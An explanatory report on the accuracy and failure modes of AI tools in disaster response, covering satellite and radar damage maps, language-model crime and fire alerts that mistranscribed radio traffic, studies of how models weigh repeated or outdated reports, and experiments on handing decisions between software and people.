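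Radar may map earthquake damage better than ordinary images do. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025) compared maps of the Turkish earthquakes with a very large set of ground observations. The radar maps had an F1 score of 0.47, against 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15 for maps from ordinary images. However, the researchers had made the radar maps themselves, and 0.47 is still a low score. Voelker and colleagues found that radar maps with pixels of 7 to 30 metres could not grade individual buildings, so such maps are more useful for choosing a neighbourhood than a building.

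### Myanmar, March 2025

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay on the afternoon of Friday 28 March 2025. A satellite passed over the city just after sunrise the next day, but cloud blocked its view. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Microsoft's AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role* that usable images from a second satellite reached Microsoft around midday on Saturday, Mandalay time. That was almost a full day after the earthquake, and the analysis had not begun.

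The lab built a model specifically for Mandalay. It found 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and another 1,524 with 20% to 80%. Microsoft shared the map with aid groups including the Red Cross, and warned that it needed checking on the ground. The HASTE report by Robinson and colleagues lists the Myanmar response but gives no accuracy figures for it.

The UN's humanitarian office and the Red Cross federation also asked the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) for help on the day of the earthquake. UNOSAT published a live map that day showing how many people lived where the shaking was strong. Analysts there and at two other agencies then compared images from before and after the earthquake by eye. UNOSAT's *M7.7 28 March 2025 Sagaing Earthquake, Satellite-Based Comprehensive Damage Assessment Report* (2025) gives their final count of 28,672 buildings with "visible damage", though the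 analysts had classed 72% of these as only potentially damaged.

That report came out on 13 June, eleven weeks after the earthquake, and still described the analysis as unverified in the field. No ground survey seems to have been published for either map, so their precision and recall are unknown.

### What goes wrong

Cloud is the easiest problem to recognise. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings that Microsoft's lab tried to assess around Black River, Jamaica. Smoke has the same effect after a fire. Radar works through both, but a radar satellite may take days to pass over the affected area.

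Old "before" images cause errors that are harder to spot. Some of UNOSAT's dated from December 2021, more than three years before the earthquake, so a house demolished in 2024 could look as if the earthquake had destroyed it. HASTE doesn't compare before and after images, but the building footprints it uses may also be years old. A new building may have no footprint, and a misaligned footprint makes the software analyze the wrong pixels.

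The most dangerous damage to miss may be "pancake" collapse, in which a building's storeys drop onto one another beneath the roof. *The role of space-based observation in understanding and responding to active tectonics* warns that ordinary satellite images may not readily show it. In Antakya, Voelker and colleagues found a building with damage to its sides. Engineers on the ground had graded the building as very heavily damaged, but Microsoft's map gave it 0% damage.

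Damage maps can also miss total destruction. HASTE checks for damage mainly inside a building's footprint, so it can miss rubble that has fallen outside. When Ramachandran and colleagues reviewed images of 50 health facilities, they judged that one or both maps were wrong about the damage at 11, six of which appeared completely destroyed.

Classifiers also do worse on types of building missing from their training data. Utkar (2026) writes in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that training data often come from a narrow set of places, and that models can mistake shadows or debris for structural damage. Labelling buildings in the affected city helps with unfamiliar styles, but the analyst can label only damage visible in the image.

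Some models classify a building partly by its neighbours. Guo and colleagues tested nine and found that all nine missed a third to half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. The researchers also moved intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' own pixels. In disasters other than floods, the models then classified 73% to 87% of these buildings as damaged.

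Damage usually comes in clusters, so this shortcut works well on xBD. Excluding floods, only 10% of damaged buildings in xBD have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye. Guo and colleagues built an add-on that examines each building separately. It cut the false flags in the moving test by 40% to 69%, but reduced errors by only 8% to 18% on real buildings that differed from their neighbours.

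Drones solve some of these problems because they can fly below cloud and photograph walls at an angle. Researchers at Texas A&M University used a drone-based damage classifier, CLARKE, during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. But drones cannot see inside buildings either, and bad weather can ground them. One team can return with 350 gigabytes of images, and during Hurricane Ian the researchers' uploads quickly overwhelmed a Starlink satellite connection.

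Benchmarks can miss this hidden damage because their "correct" grades often come from people looking at the same kind of image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) reports no known earlier study of how well such human grades agree with each other or with ground surveys. Most of HASTE's published accuracy figures have the same weakness. Its 96% recall at Black River measures agreement with a person reading the image, and nobody checked those buildings on foot.

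### Sending rescue teams on the first day

Suppose that an earthquake destroys 5% of a city's 10,000 buildings. A classifier finds 80% of the 500 destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500. It flags

400 + 475 = 875 buildings,

of which 400, or 46%, are destroyed. It misses 100. Most of the flags are wrong even though the classifier rarely makes a mistake about a standing building, because there are 19 standing buildings for every destroyed one.

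This classifier grades 94% of the buildings correctly, but a map that marked every building as intact would be 95% accurate and would miss every damaged one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a damage map. In exercises, emergency managers in Florida told the CLARKE researcher Thomas Manzini that they could work with 50% accuracy if the results came within a day. That is reasonable if it means that half of the flagged buildings are damaged, but not if it means that the map gets half of all buildings wrong.

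Suppose rescuers can check 200 buildings on the first day. If they choose at random, they will reach about 10 destroyed buildings. If they choose from the flagged ones, they will reach about 91, so even a map with many false flags is very useful for deciding where to go first.

The map is much less useful for deciding where not to go. Checking all 9,125 unflagged buildings to find the 100 missed ones would take more than six weeks at this rate. Some of the missed buildings may be pancake collapses with people trapped inside. Rescuers should respond to a call for help from an unflagged building, and commanders should not dismiss the call because of the map.

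The map may also arrive too late to guide the first teams. In Mandalay, teams had been working for nearly a day before Microsoft received a clear image. By then, a map is more useful for deciding where to send reinforcements, especially to badly damaged areas where few people have called for help.

Grouping buildings by area can make up for some of the misses. When Ramachandran and colleagues flagged every health facility in the worst-hit patches of each city, recall rose from 43% to 71% for Microsoft's map and 57% for Google's, but false alarms rose too. The trade is sensible when choosing where to put a field hospital, but less so when a crew is deciding which building to dig through.

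### "No damage detected" and "not observed"

Suppose that the same city has another 1,000 buildings under cloud, and that the earthquake destroyed 5% of those as well.

| Mark on the map | Buildings | Destroyed | Chance that a building is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage detected | 875 | 400 | 46% |
| No damage detected | 9,125 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Not observed | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A building hidden by cloud is more than four times as likely to have been destroyed as one that the classifier examined and did not flag. If a quick visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of destruction is above 3%, rescuers should visit the unobserved buildings and leave the unflagged ones for later. They cannot tell the two groups apart on a map that leaves both blank.

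The 1.1% also depends on good recall. If the classifier found only half of the destroyed buildings, as Copernicus did in Turkey, an unflagged building would have a 2.7% chance of being destroyed. "No damage detected" would then lower the estimated risk by less than half, so "safe" would be a bad label.

Unobserved places may be worse off than average. Smoke, for example, is often thickest near the fire, and Utkar reports that the areas with the least data were sometimes also the most vulnerable. He recommends marking these areas for closer review instead of treating them as low priority.

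HASTE marks buildings under cloud as "unknown". At Black River, a map without that mark would have shown more than half of the buildings as undamaged. In Myanmar, UNOSAT outlined the areas that analysts had examined, which made up less than 2% of the affected regions. Tohoku University's disaster institute found signs of change outside the areas where the agencies were working and warned that those places might also have been affected (IRIDeS, 2025), so readers could not safely take a lack of damage markers there as good news.

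### When maps disagree

Mapping agencies try to avoid duplicate work. In Myanmar they divided the area between them on a shared online platform, which showed the status of each zone and linked to the finished maps. This lets scarce analysts cover more ground, but fewer places get a second assessment.

Where several maps did cover the same area, their totals could differ greatly. *Damage Density Analysis from UNOSAT*, from the Myanmar Information Management Unit (MIMU), gives the three agencies' joint count for the city of Mandalay. MIMU also made its own map by combining UNOSAT's early results with other images and some checks by staff on the ground. UNU-INWEH, a United Nations University institute, used radar.

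| Method | Area | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI | Mandalay | 515 with 80–100% damage, 1,524 with 20–80% |
| Analysts at three agencies | City of Mandalay | 1,076 destroyed or damaged, 519 potentially damaged |
| Analysts, with some field checks | Mandalay and Sagaing areas | 1,853 destroyed or damaged, 2,290 possibly damaged |
| Radar | Seven cities, including Mandalay | More than 157,000 likely damaged |

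The first three counts are fairly close, given their different boundaries and definitions. The radar estimate is far higher, and five extra cities are unlikely to explain the gap, but coarse pixels might. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *Widespread transboundary damage by the M7.7 earthquake that struck Myanmar* used data from the same type of radar satellite, with pixels 30 metres wide. A pixel that size can contain several houses, so one collapse might make all of them look damaged. The analysts probably also missed many damaged buildings, as in Turkey, but even doubling their count would leave it far below 157,000.

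After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, Robinson and colleagues had overlapping images of some places. Where the results differed, they recorded the disagreement as uncertainty about the building. This preserves a useful warning, provided that responders see it on the map.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* describes how the volunteer mapping organisation combined up to three AI maps to see where they agreed, then had 600 volunteers check the results against images over four days. The team found decisions easy when many volunteers agreed and hard when their votes conflicted, and acknowledged that several people can make the same mistake. If a pancake collapse leaves the roof looking intact in the images, adding more volunteers will not reveal it.

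Ground reports can show damage that satellites and drones miss. Someone standing in the street, for example, can photograph a crushed ground floor that no satellite would show. UNOSAT's free phone app, designed for slow connections, lets anyone add a photograph and its location to the live map. When few people are available to check buildings, a good place to start is with those on which two maps disagree, plus a random sample of buildings that every map shows as undamaged. The random sample helps estimate how many collapses all the maps missed.

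## Language models that summarise emergency radio and draft warnings

In a large disaster, responders receive far more radio calls, phone calls and social media posts than anyone can follow. At the Eaton Fire, callers and crews reported flames west of Lake Avenue for hours before anybody put the reports together. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write it, can sort such reports in seconds. They can also turn an emergency manager's notes into a public warning. But they can mistranscribe a word, miss a date or add a detail nobody reported, and the result reads as fluently as a correct summary.

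### From a radio call to a phone alert

CrimeRadar is a free phone app that lets users follow emergency radio across the United States. CrimeRadar's App Store page describes alerts for "everything from wildfires to highway accidents and police callouts". An alert goes through five steps, according to the app's own description and a company statement to the Athol Daily News:

1. Speech recognition turns public dispatch audio into text.
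2. A language model writes a short summary.
3. Software checks the address and puts the incident on a map.
4. Other AI systems screen the post, and people review some sensitive ones, such as those involving children.
5. The app alerts users who have asked to hear about that kind of incident.

An error at any step passes to the next. In April 2026, an error in the first step, transcription, led the CrimeRadar app to falsely report a shooting at a Missouri primary school with about 320 pupils. Officers radio "show me out at" when they leave the car, so that the dispatcher can log their location. CrimeRadar's software transcribed the phrase as "shooting at", according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids*. School officials put their plan for responding to a shooting into action.

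Even a very accurate transcriber will produce mostly false reports of something so rare, for the same reason that most flags on a damage map can be wrong. If officers used the phrase at schools 100,000 times for every real shooting, and the software mistranscribed it once in every 10,000 uses, there would be 10 false reports for every real one. The police can hear the radio, so the alert mainly reaches people who cannot tell the real report from the false ones.

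One remedy is to wait for a second transmission. A real shooting would soon lead to radio calls for ambulances and more officers, so silence after the first report suggests an error, just as the lack of further detections did for the falsely reported Nevada earthquake.

CrimeRadar apologised and said that it had updated its audio processing and strengthened its checks on "any incident involving schools and firearms". Seventeen days later, its software wrongly transcribed a person's name on the police radio in Orange, Massachusetts, as "shooter at Town Hall". The company told the Athol Daily News that this report had not met its criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents. The strengthened checks may not have covered the report because it involved a town hall rather than a school.

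Screening by a second AI system helps only if that system uses the recording. If it reads only the transcript, any mistake there carries over, causing a common-cause failure. CrimeRadar's statement does not make clear whether its screening uses the recording. In a case from Bend, Oregon, the app turned an officer's "Shop with a Cop" charity event into "shot with the cop", although a person listening to the murky recording could make out the right words.

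Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the newspaper that developers have much less recorded speech than text to train on, and that very little of that speech is dispatch radio, which uses codes and has poor sound. She expects the software to improve as more recordings become available. Another app, Citizen, published AI-written alerts without prior human review, and one of them changed "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident", according to 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*.

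### A drill reported as a fire

On 30 January 2026, firefighters in Frederick, Colorado, were training for a commercial fire when some residents received a notification that crews were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. CrimeRadar had posted a report of a downtown fire, but the fire district's spokesperson could not confirm which app had sent the notification, according to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*.

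The software probably transcribed the words correctly. Waiting for a second transmission would not have helped, because a realistic drill produces plenty of consistent radio traffic. If the crews announced the drill once at the start, a program that summarises each transmission separately would have had no record of the announcement when it summarised the next one. If they never mentioned it on the air, only a phone call to the fire district could have confirmed that it was a drill.

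The district plans to hold future exercises on a channel that does not air publicly. That should prevent a repeat in Frederick, but every other department would have to do the same to prevent one elsewhere. In July 2026, police in Waco, Texas, warned residents about AI-generated alerts after a report of an officer shooting turned out to be another training exercise (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*).

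Summaries can also contain details that were never on the radio. CrimeRadar reported that a Boulder firefighter had gone to hospital after a medical emergency and that "the firefighter's condition was not disclosed". The dispatcher had apparently said "fire rider", the local term for a firefighter who rides in an ambulance to look after a patient. Because of the mishearing, CrimeRadar reported the firefighter as the patient, and the stock phrase about their condition made it sound as if someone had asked and officials had declined to answer.

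Locations are especially easy to get wrong. In February 2026 the app reported an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, although the linked audio gave no location and the city had received no reports of one. In Columbia, Missouri, it reported that a teenager had been shot downtown, citing dispatches from three other counties. The alert also mentioned a "Genevieve County", which does not exist in Missouri, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*. A program could catch errors like these by checking each place name against a list of real places and the area the radio channel serves.

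CrimeRadar is often right, though. On the day of the false Longmont report, it posted about 60 incidents in the area, including an accurate description of a fire beside a highway. Firehouse does not give an error rate, and nobody can calculate one from the mistakes that made the news.

### An old post and a chatbot's forecast

In autumn 2025 the neighbourhood app Nextdoor sent an alert about an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder. Nextdoor uses AI software from Samdesk to generate its alerts. According to a Boulder police spokesperson quoted by Firehouse, the AI had taken the information from an old online post. The alert could have copied the post accurately and still have been false when it was sent.

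A post has at least two dates, that of the event and that of publication. A program that checks only when the post appeared would treat an old shooting as news if someone shared a 2021 article about it today. If the program can't establish when the event happened, it should hold the alert until a person has checked.

CrimeRadar has made a smaller dating error. It described an incident at a shop in Greenfield, Massachusetts, fairly accurately but listed it at 6:32 p.m., although the emergency call came in at 9:32. Pacific and Eastern time differ by three hours, so a time-zone mistake seems likely. In a flood or wildfire, a report that appears three hours older than it is could be passed over for one that is actually older.

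The third incident occurred as Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf Coast in October 2026. The emergency manager of Mobile County, Alabama, urged residents to get updates from trusted sources such as the National Weather Service, according to *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates* (Duggins, 2026). But another trusted source, a local emergency manager, published an incorrect chatbot-made graphic of where a "sting jet" might threaten the Alabama coast. A sting jet is a narrow stream of descending air that can bring a burst of extreme wind, and meteorologists normally associate it with mid-latitude winter storms, not hurricanes.

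The story comes second-hand from Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety and heard it from a meteorologist. She said in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) that the manager had wanted to draw attention to the risk in the county. The chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", she said, but the graphic "was not meteorologically accurate".

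The manager had asked for help with communication but also received a forecast. A meteorologist could have caught this before publication. Most emergency agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts believe that many staff use it anyway. A ban that people ignore may be worse than a rule requiring review, because staff who have secretly used a chatbot can't easily ask a colleague to check the result.

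| Incident | Where the error entered | Who could have caught it | How the correction spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| School shooting, Missouri | Hearing | Anyone who replayed the recording | Users flagged the alert, and the company says its system corrected it and stopped distribution |
| Downtown fire, Frederick | Interpretation | The fire district, or anyone in the building | Someone in the building commented on Facebook, and the fire district posted an explanation |
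| Active shooter, Boulder | Dating | Anyone who traced the original post | Worried residents called dispatchers, and police had to establish the facts |
| Isaias wind graphic | Invention | A meteorologist, before publication | A meteorologist telephoned Myers |

The apps sent false alarms, but a chatbot can also lead people to ignore a real warning. On 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts. Beaty (2025) reports in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* that AI-generated videos of giant waves soon drew millions of views, and that Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, wrongly told users the alerts had been cancelled. A false all-clear can be more dangerous than a false alarm, because people who believe it may go back to the beach rather than just lose an afternoon. A chatbot should therefore report a cancellation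 only when it can point to the message from the agency that issued the alert.

### Deleting an alert does not correct it

Nextdoor and CrimeRadar both say they remove inaccurate posts. CrimeRadar does this automatically when a post gets enough negative feedback, so it relies on users who know the truth to open the app and report the error. In Orange, nobody reported the false claim through the app, but a dispatcher in the next town saw it on social media and told her chief, who phoned his counterpart in Orange. The app shows incidents for two weeks, so the false report apparently stayed up until it expired.

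Removing an alert also leaves people unsure whether anything happened, Dionne Waugh of the Boulder police told Firehouse. Casey Fiesler, who researches AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, said that a correction would never reach everyone who had seen the original. Screenshots of the Frederick and Boulder alerts were already on Facebook and Reddit, where neither company could delete them.

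A company knows which phones it sent an alert to, so it could send the correction to the same phones. Neither company mentions doing so in the statements that Firehouse quotes. A good correction would repeat the original claim, so that people who saw only a screenshot can recognise which alert it refers to. It would also state that the claim was false and name the agency that confirmed this.

CrimeRadar's main reply to critics is that it has always carried a disclaimer. Users who open an alert see a note saying that the summary is AI-generated and unofficial and advising them to check official sources. But a person who reads only the notification on a locked screen may never see the note. The advice can also add to dispatchers' work. Cindy Hunter, who supervises police dispatchers in Greenfield, told the Athol Daily News that residents calling to check the app can tie up staff needed for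 emergencies.

Nextdoor expressed regret and said it had worked with the Boulder and Longmont police. It added verification for alerts about events such as mass shootings and wildfires, and gave local agencies a map on which they can flag or correct errors. This lets people who know the facts make corrections, but they may be too busy to check the map during a wildfire.

### How well models handle conflicting and outdated text

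News reports show how these systems fail but not how often. The best controlled test on crisis data is *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026), which compared 261 machine-written situation reports with 121 by humanitarian organisations. A situation report is a dated document that describes casualties, needs, blocked roads and so on for responders. Two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, wrote the machine-written reports, each from up to 400 English-language tweets posted on one day of a past disaster. Kumar scored both sets on whether they covered 15 kinds of information that professionals usually include.

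On that measure, the best set of drafts for Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, averaged 0.827 out of 1, compared with 0.821 for the professionals, when Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the professionals scored higher with each of three other AI judges.

The drafts reproduced only 11.0% of the figures in same-day official reports for Idai, 5.4% for Hurricane Irma and 8.9% for Hurricane Maria. Most of the missing figures had never been in the tweets. Kumar checked 50 official figures that the software had failed to find in the tweets, and 45 were absent. A stronger model would have had the same gaps, because it could not have extracted a death toll from tweets that didn't contain one. The models did not invent many numbers, either. Of 25 figures in the drafts that the software had matched to the tweets, 24 meant the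 same thing in both.

The drafts also included their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than professional reports did, in all 12 combinations of disaster and AI judge. Kumar recommends treating such drafts as unverified signals and not circulating them under an agency's name.

None of the test's 15 categories covered whether models admit to uncertainty. Yet early social media posts are often "fragmented, exaggerated, or contradictory", according to *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026), which argues that automated reports should give a confidence level for each claim. A 2026 competition for machine-written situation reports was meant to score confidence labels, but according to Kumar its official scoring software did not calculate that score.

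In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which source a language model follows when two disagree. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The facts were about fictional people, places and events, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Overall, the models followed government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media accounts last.

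Repeating a claim reversed this order, and the number of copies mattered far more than the number of sources. When the social media claim appeared twice and the government's only once, all 13 models switched to the social media version. The repetition moved the probability of an answer by about 30 percentage points on average, even though both copies came from the same account. When two different accounts appeared above a single copy of the claim, the models stayed with the government's version, and the probability moved by only about 6 points.

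Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government source conflicted with social media. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option.

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to pick an answer without working through the evidence first. Newer models that reason before answering may do better. Still, the results suggest an easy precaution for any model, which is to merge repeated claims before giving them to the model and list all the sources beside a single copy.

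Other recent tests look at the age of information. *FRESCO* (2026) gives a program questions about the present and a set of timestamped passages. Some passages answer the question well but are out of date, and others are current but don't contain the answer, so the program can't choose the right one by relevance or recency alone. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses outdated documents whose date is the only sign of their age. Emergencies present a similar problem, because a road report from this morning isn't marked as outdated once it no longer applies.

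AI agents that keep notes over a long incident may also retrieve an old value after storing a newer one. *StaleBench* (2026) tests for this, but its facts, like those in *FRESCO*, are encyclopaedic and change over months or years. Road conditions and river levels can change within the hour, so a system that passes these tests might still treat a four-hour-old road report as recent.

### The case for AI-drafted warnings

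Human-written warnings are often poor. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example from a simulated train derailment. The warning locates the accident by railway milepost and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately", which few residents would recognise as an instruction to shelter in place. Bittle reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information they assume people already have.

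A language model could turn that alert into something like this:

> Poisonous gas is leaking from a derailed train. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now and close all doors and windows. Do not try to drive away.

A person can check this against the original in under a minute, because the original contains the hazard, the area and the instructions. Nobody could check the Isaias graphic that way, because the chatbot itself had supplied the meteorology. A sensible rule would let a model reword facts an official has approved and require it to leave a visible blank wherever a fact is missing.

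There is some evidence that people respond well to AI-written messages. In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran AI-written and human-written Facebook advertisements about emergency preparedness. The AI-written ones caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer, according to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*. The researchers considered the extra concern useful because people who feel safe may not prepare.

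However, the study measured reactions such as clicks, comments and likes, not whether anyone stored water or left home. Credibility also makes a wrong warning more dangerous, even though it helps a correct one.

Translation may be the strongest argument for these tools. Few emergency offices have someone on duty overnight who can write in Vietnamese or Arabic. The Texas team surveyed Austin residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean, and began building a multilingual chatbot for the city. The chatbot had trouble with regional variations and words that have no English equivalent. For the most urgent messages, an agency could have native speakers approve standard warnings in advance, so the software fills in only the place and time.

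AI tools can also help staff find relevant information. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a system that filters and sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports for emergency professionals. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes an "AI Situation Room" that compares evidence from several sources, generates alternative interpretations and gives each a confidence level. Human analysts check the work at critical stages. The paper reports that pilot projects reduced overload and made judgements easier to trace, but it gives no measurements.

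CrimeRadar already links each summary to the original recording, which is one of the most useful features. In the Longmont case, nobody on the recording mentioned a location, but users had to listen to it to find that out, and the link made the report look better supported than it was. A stronger design would link each claim separately. "Apartment fire" would link to the seconds of audio in which the dispatcher mentioned it, and "Longmont" would have no link. The software could detect the missing link before sending the alert.

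### Is the bridge open?

Suppose that at 6:00 p.m. during a flood, an ambulance crew needs to know whether it can cross the Mill Road bridge. There are four reports.

| Posted | Source | Report | When someone saw the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | Road crew, by radio | Open | 2:00 p.m. |
| 3:30 p.m. | County website, quoting the road crew | Open | 2:00 p.m. |
| 5:10 p.m. | Neighbourhood group, sharing the county's page | Open | 2:00 p.m. |
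| 5:40 p.m. | 911 caller | Water across the road | 5:40 p.m. |

The summary "Most reports indicate that the bridge is open" would be accurate as a count of reports but careless, because the three "open" reports come from one sighting four hours ago. Both tendencies that Schuster and colleagues found would push a model towards this mistake, since the old report is official and appears more often.

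Suppose that before any reports arrive, the chance that the bridge is under water at 6:00 is 20%, or odds of 20 to 80. A fresh report of flooding multiplies the odds by 8, and one that the bridge is open divides them by 4.

| How the program treats the "open" reports | Odds of flooding | Chance that the bridge is flooded |
|---|---|---|
| As three fresh, independent reports | 2.5 to 80 | 3% |
| As one fresh report | 40 to 80 | 33% |
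| As one report too old to count | 160 to 80 | 67% |

If a detour adds 10 minutes to the ambulance's trip, and reaching a flooded bridge and turning back adds 40, the cost-loss rule favours the detour when the chance of flooding exceeds 10/40, or 25%. The first program sends the ambulance to the bridge, while the other two send it on the detour. Tracing the reports to their origin changes the decision, even without considering their age.

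A good summary would give the crew the newest sighting first and leave the disagreement visible:

> **Mill Road bridge may be flooded (unconfirmed as of 6:00 p.m.).** A 911 caller reported water across the road at 5:40 p.m., but nobody has checked yet. A road crew saw the bridge open at 2:00 p.m. Posts at 3:30 and 5:10 p.m. repeat the road crew's report and are not new sightings. Use another route until someone checks the bridge.

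Both sightings may be right, since the river could have risen after 2:00. The caller could also have named the wrong bridge. The summary leaves both possibilities open and includes what a dispatcher would need to find out to decide between them.

The software needs to record who saw the bridge and when, separately from who passed the report on. Many copies are easy to find because they share links, quotations or identical photographs. Paraphrases are harder to detect, and software that merges too readily will also combine independent reports. Two drivers who each post "bridge is fine" at 5:50 might have crossed it separately, and merging their posts would discard real confirmation. When the software cannot tell, it should list the posts as possibly related so that the dispatcher can ask the people who posted them.

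The summary also has to change as new reports arrive. If a road crew radios at 6:20 that the road is dry, the bridge can go back to "open", with the new time beside it. The 5:40 call should stay in the record, because if the caller named the wrong bridge, another bridge is flooded.

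## Experiments on handing disaster decisions to people

Handing a difficult decision from software to a person helps only if the person decides better than the software would have, and in time. Suppose a decision aid would be right in 70% of the difficult cases it hands over, and a person in 80%. If a quarter of the person's answers arrive too late to use, only 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the cases get a correct decision in time, fewer than the 70% the aid would get right alone. Using the aid's answer whenever the person misses the deadline raises the figure to 60% + 0.70 × 0.25 = 77.5%.

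These percentages are assumed. Experiments can measure the real ones, but few have done so in disasters.

### An AI agent against 61 people

Researchers at Cranfield University compared an AI agent with people who had lived through disasters or worked in them. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, built scenarios of up to five decisions each:

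1. Is a social media post, with its picture, informative about the disaster?
2. Does a post concern affected people, damaged infrastructure, rescue and donations, or something else?
3. Does a post show severe damage, or little or none?
4. Does a satellite image show major damage?
5. Does a drone image show a destroyed building?

At each level, a neural network classified the post or image and scored each possible answer. The agent received only these scores, not the posts or images. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to earn more points. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong one lost 5 and ended the scenario. The agent could also ask for more data up to five times per level, losing 1 point each time.

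The trained agent was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for the people, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The paper's figure of 38.93% higher accuracy is the relative difference. Choosing the answer with the highest score was right 82% of the time, so the classifiers account for about 19 of the 25 points and the reinforcement learning for about 6.

Small error rates add up over five decisions. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 88% of the time gets all five right in 0.88⁵, or about 53%, of scenarios. The paper reports perfect scores in 1,736 of 1,809 test scenarios, or 96%, which is hard to reconcile with the average score of 1.4 out of 5 that it also reports.

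The paper also reports "60.94% greater stability" than choosing the highest score, based on the standard deviation of the accuracy. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation depends only on the accuracy p:

√(p × (1 − p)).

This gives 0.384 for choosing the highest score, which matches the paper's figure. It gives 0.325 for the agent, but the paper reports 0.15. The researchers probably averaged the agent's results over several decisions before measuring the spread. If both figures were calculated the same way, the improvement would be about 15%.

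### Was it a fair comparison?

The people saw the posts and images but not the classifiers' scores, because Dcruz and colleagues wanted to imitate responders who work without analytical tools. The experiment therefore compares software with unaided people. It did not test how well people do when they can see what the software found, as they normally would in a handover.

The scoring also favoured the software. To simplify the task, the researchers merged some damage grades, so a building with minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. The classifiers learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while the people had a short training section.

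The 61 participants were 12 people involved in running rescue or relief operations, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims. The researchers found many of them through Facebook and LinkedIn. The 12 professionals were right 65.2% of the time and the victims 65.8%. Professionals probably don't practise sorting posts and image patches into a dataset's categories, which would explain the low human score better than the inclusion of victims and volunteers.

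The option to ask for more data comes closest to deferral. People used it in about 10% of decisions, while the trained agent never did, according to the paper's summary. However, a request brought up another randomly chosen post or image and gave no further information about the first, so the agent had little reason to learn when its information was inadequate.

### Few studies observe a real response

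*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies and sorts them into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Most of the studies present a system, a framework or a simulation. Empirical evidence was a selection criterion, but the review includes some purely conceptual work, such as a model of emergency logistics with no performance results.

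The review doesn't report how many studies observed people using AI in a real response. One system it describes, AIDR, combined human labelling of tweets with machine learning during the response to an earthquake in Pakistan. The review reports only the classifier's accuracy, which does not show whether anyone made better decisions. Domfeh and Dancy call for more real-world deployments and long-term studies.

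Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026) reviewed a neighbouring field in *AI in Disaster Medicine* and found 168 studies. Of these, 13 tested a system on outside data and only 2 tested one prospectively in the real world.

Disasters are too rare and chaotic for most controlled trials. Ambulance dispatchers make similar decisions every day, under time pressure and with only a caller's description to go on, so some of the best evidence comes from dispatch centres.

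### Dispatchers who reject good advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

A trial in Copenhagen tested software that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly showed or hid these alerts. Their main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw the alert, missing 22 of 318, and 90.5% when the alert was hidden. This difference could easily be due to chance.

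They had some reason to be sceptical, because about 82% of the alerts were false. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts helped. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but the comparison group recognised 90.5% of cases, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 points.

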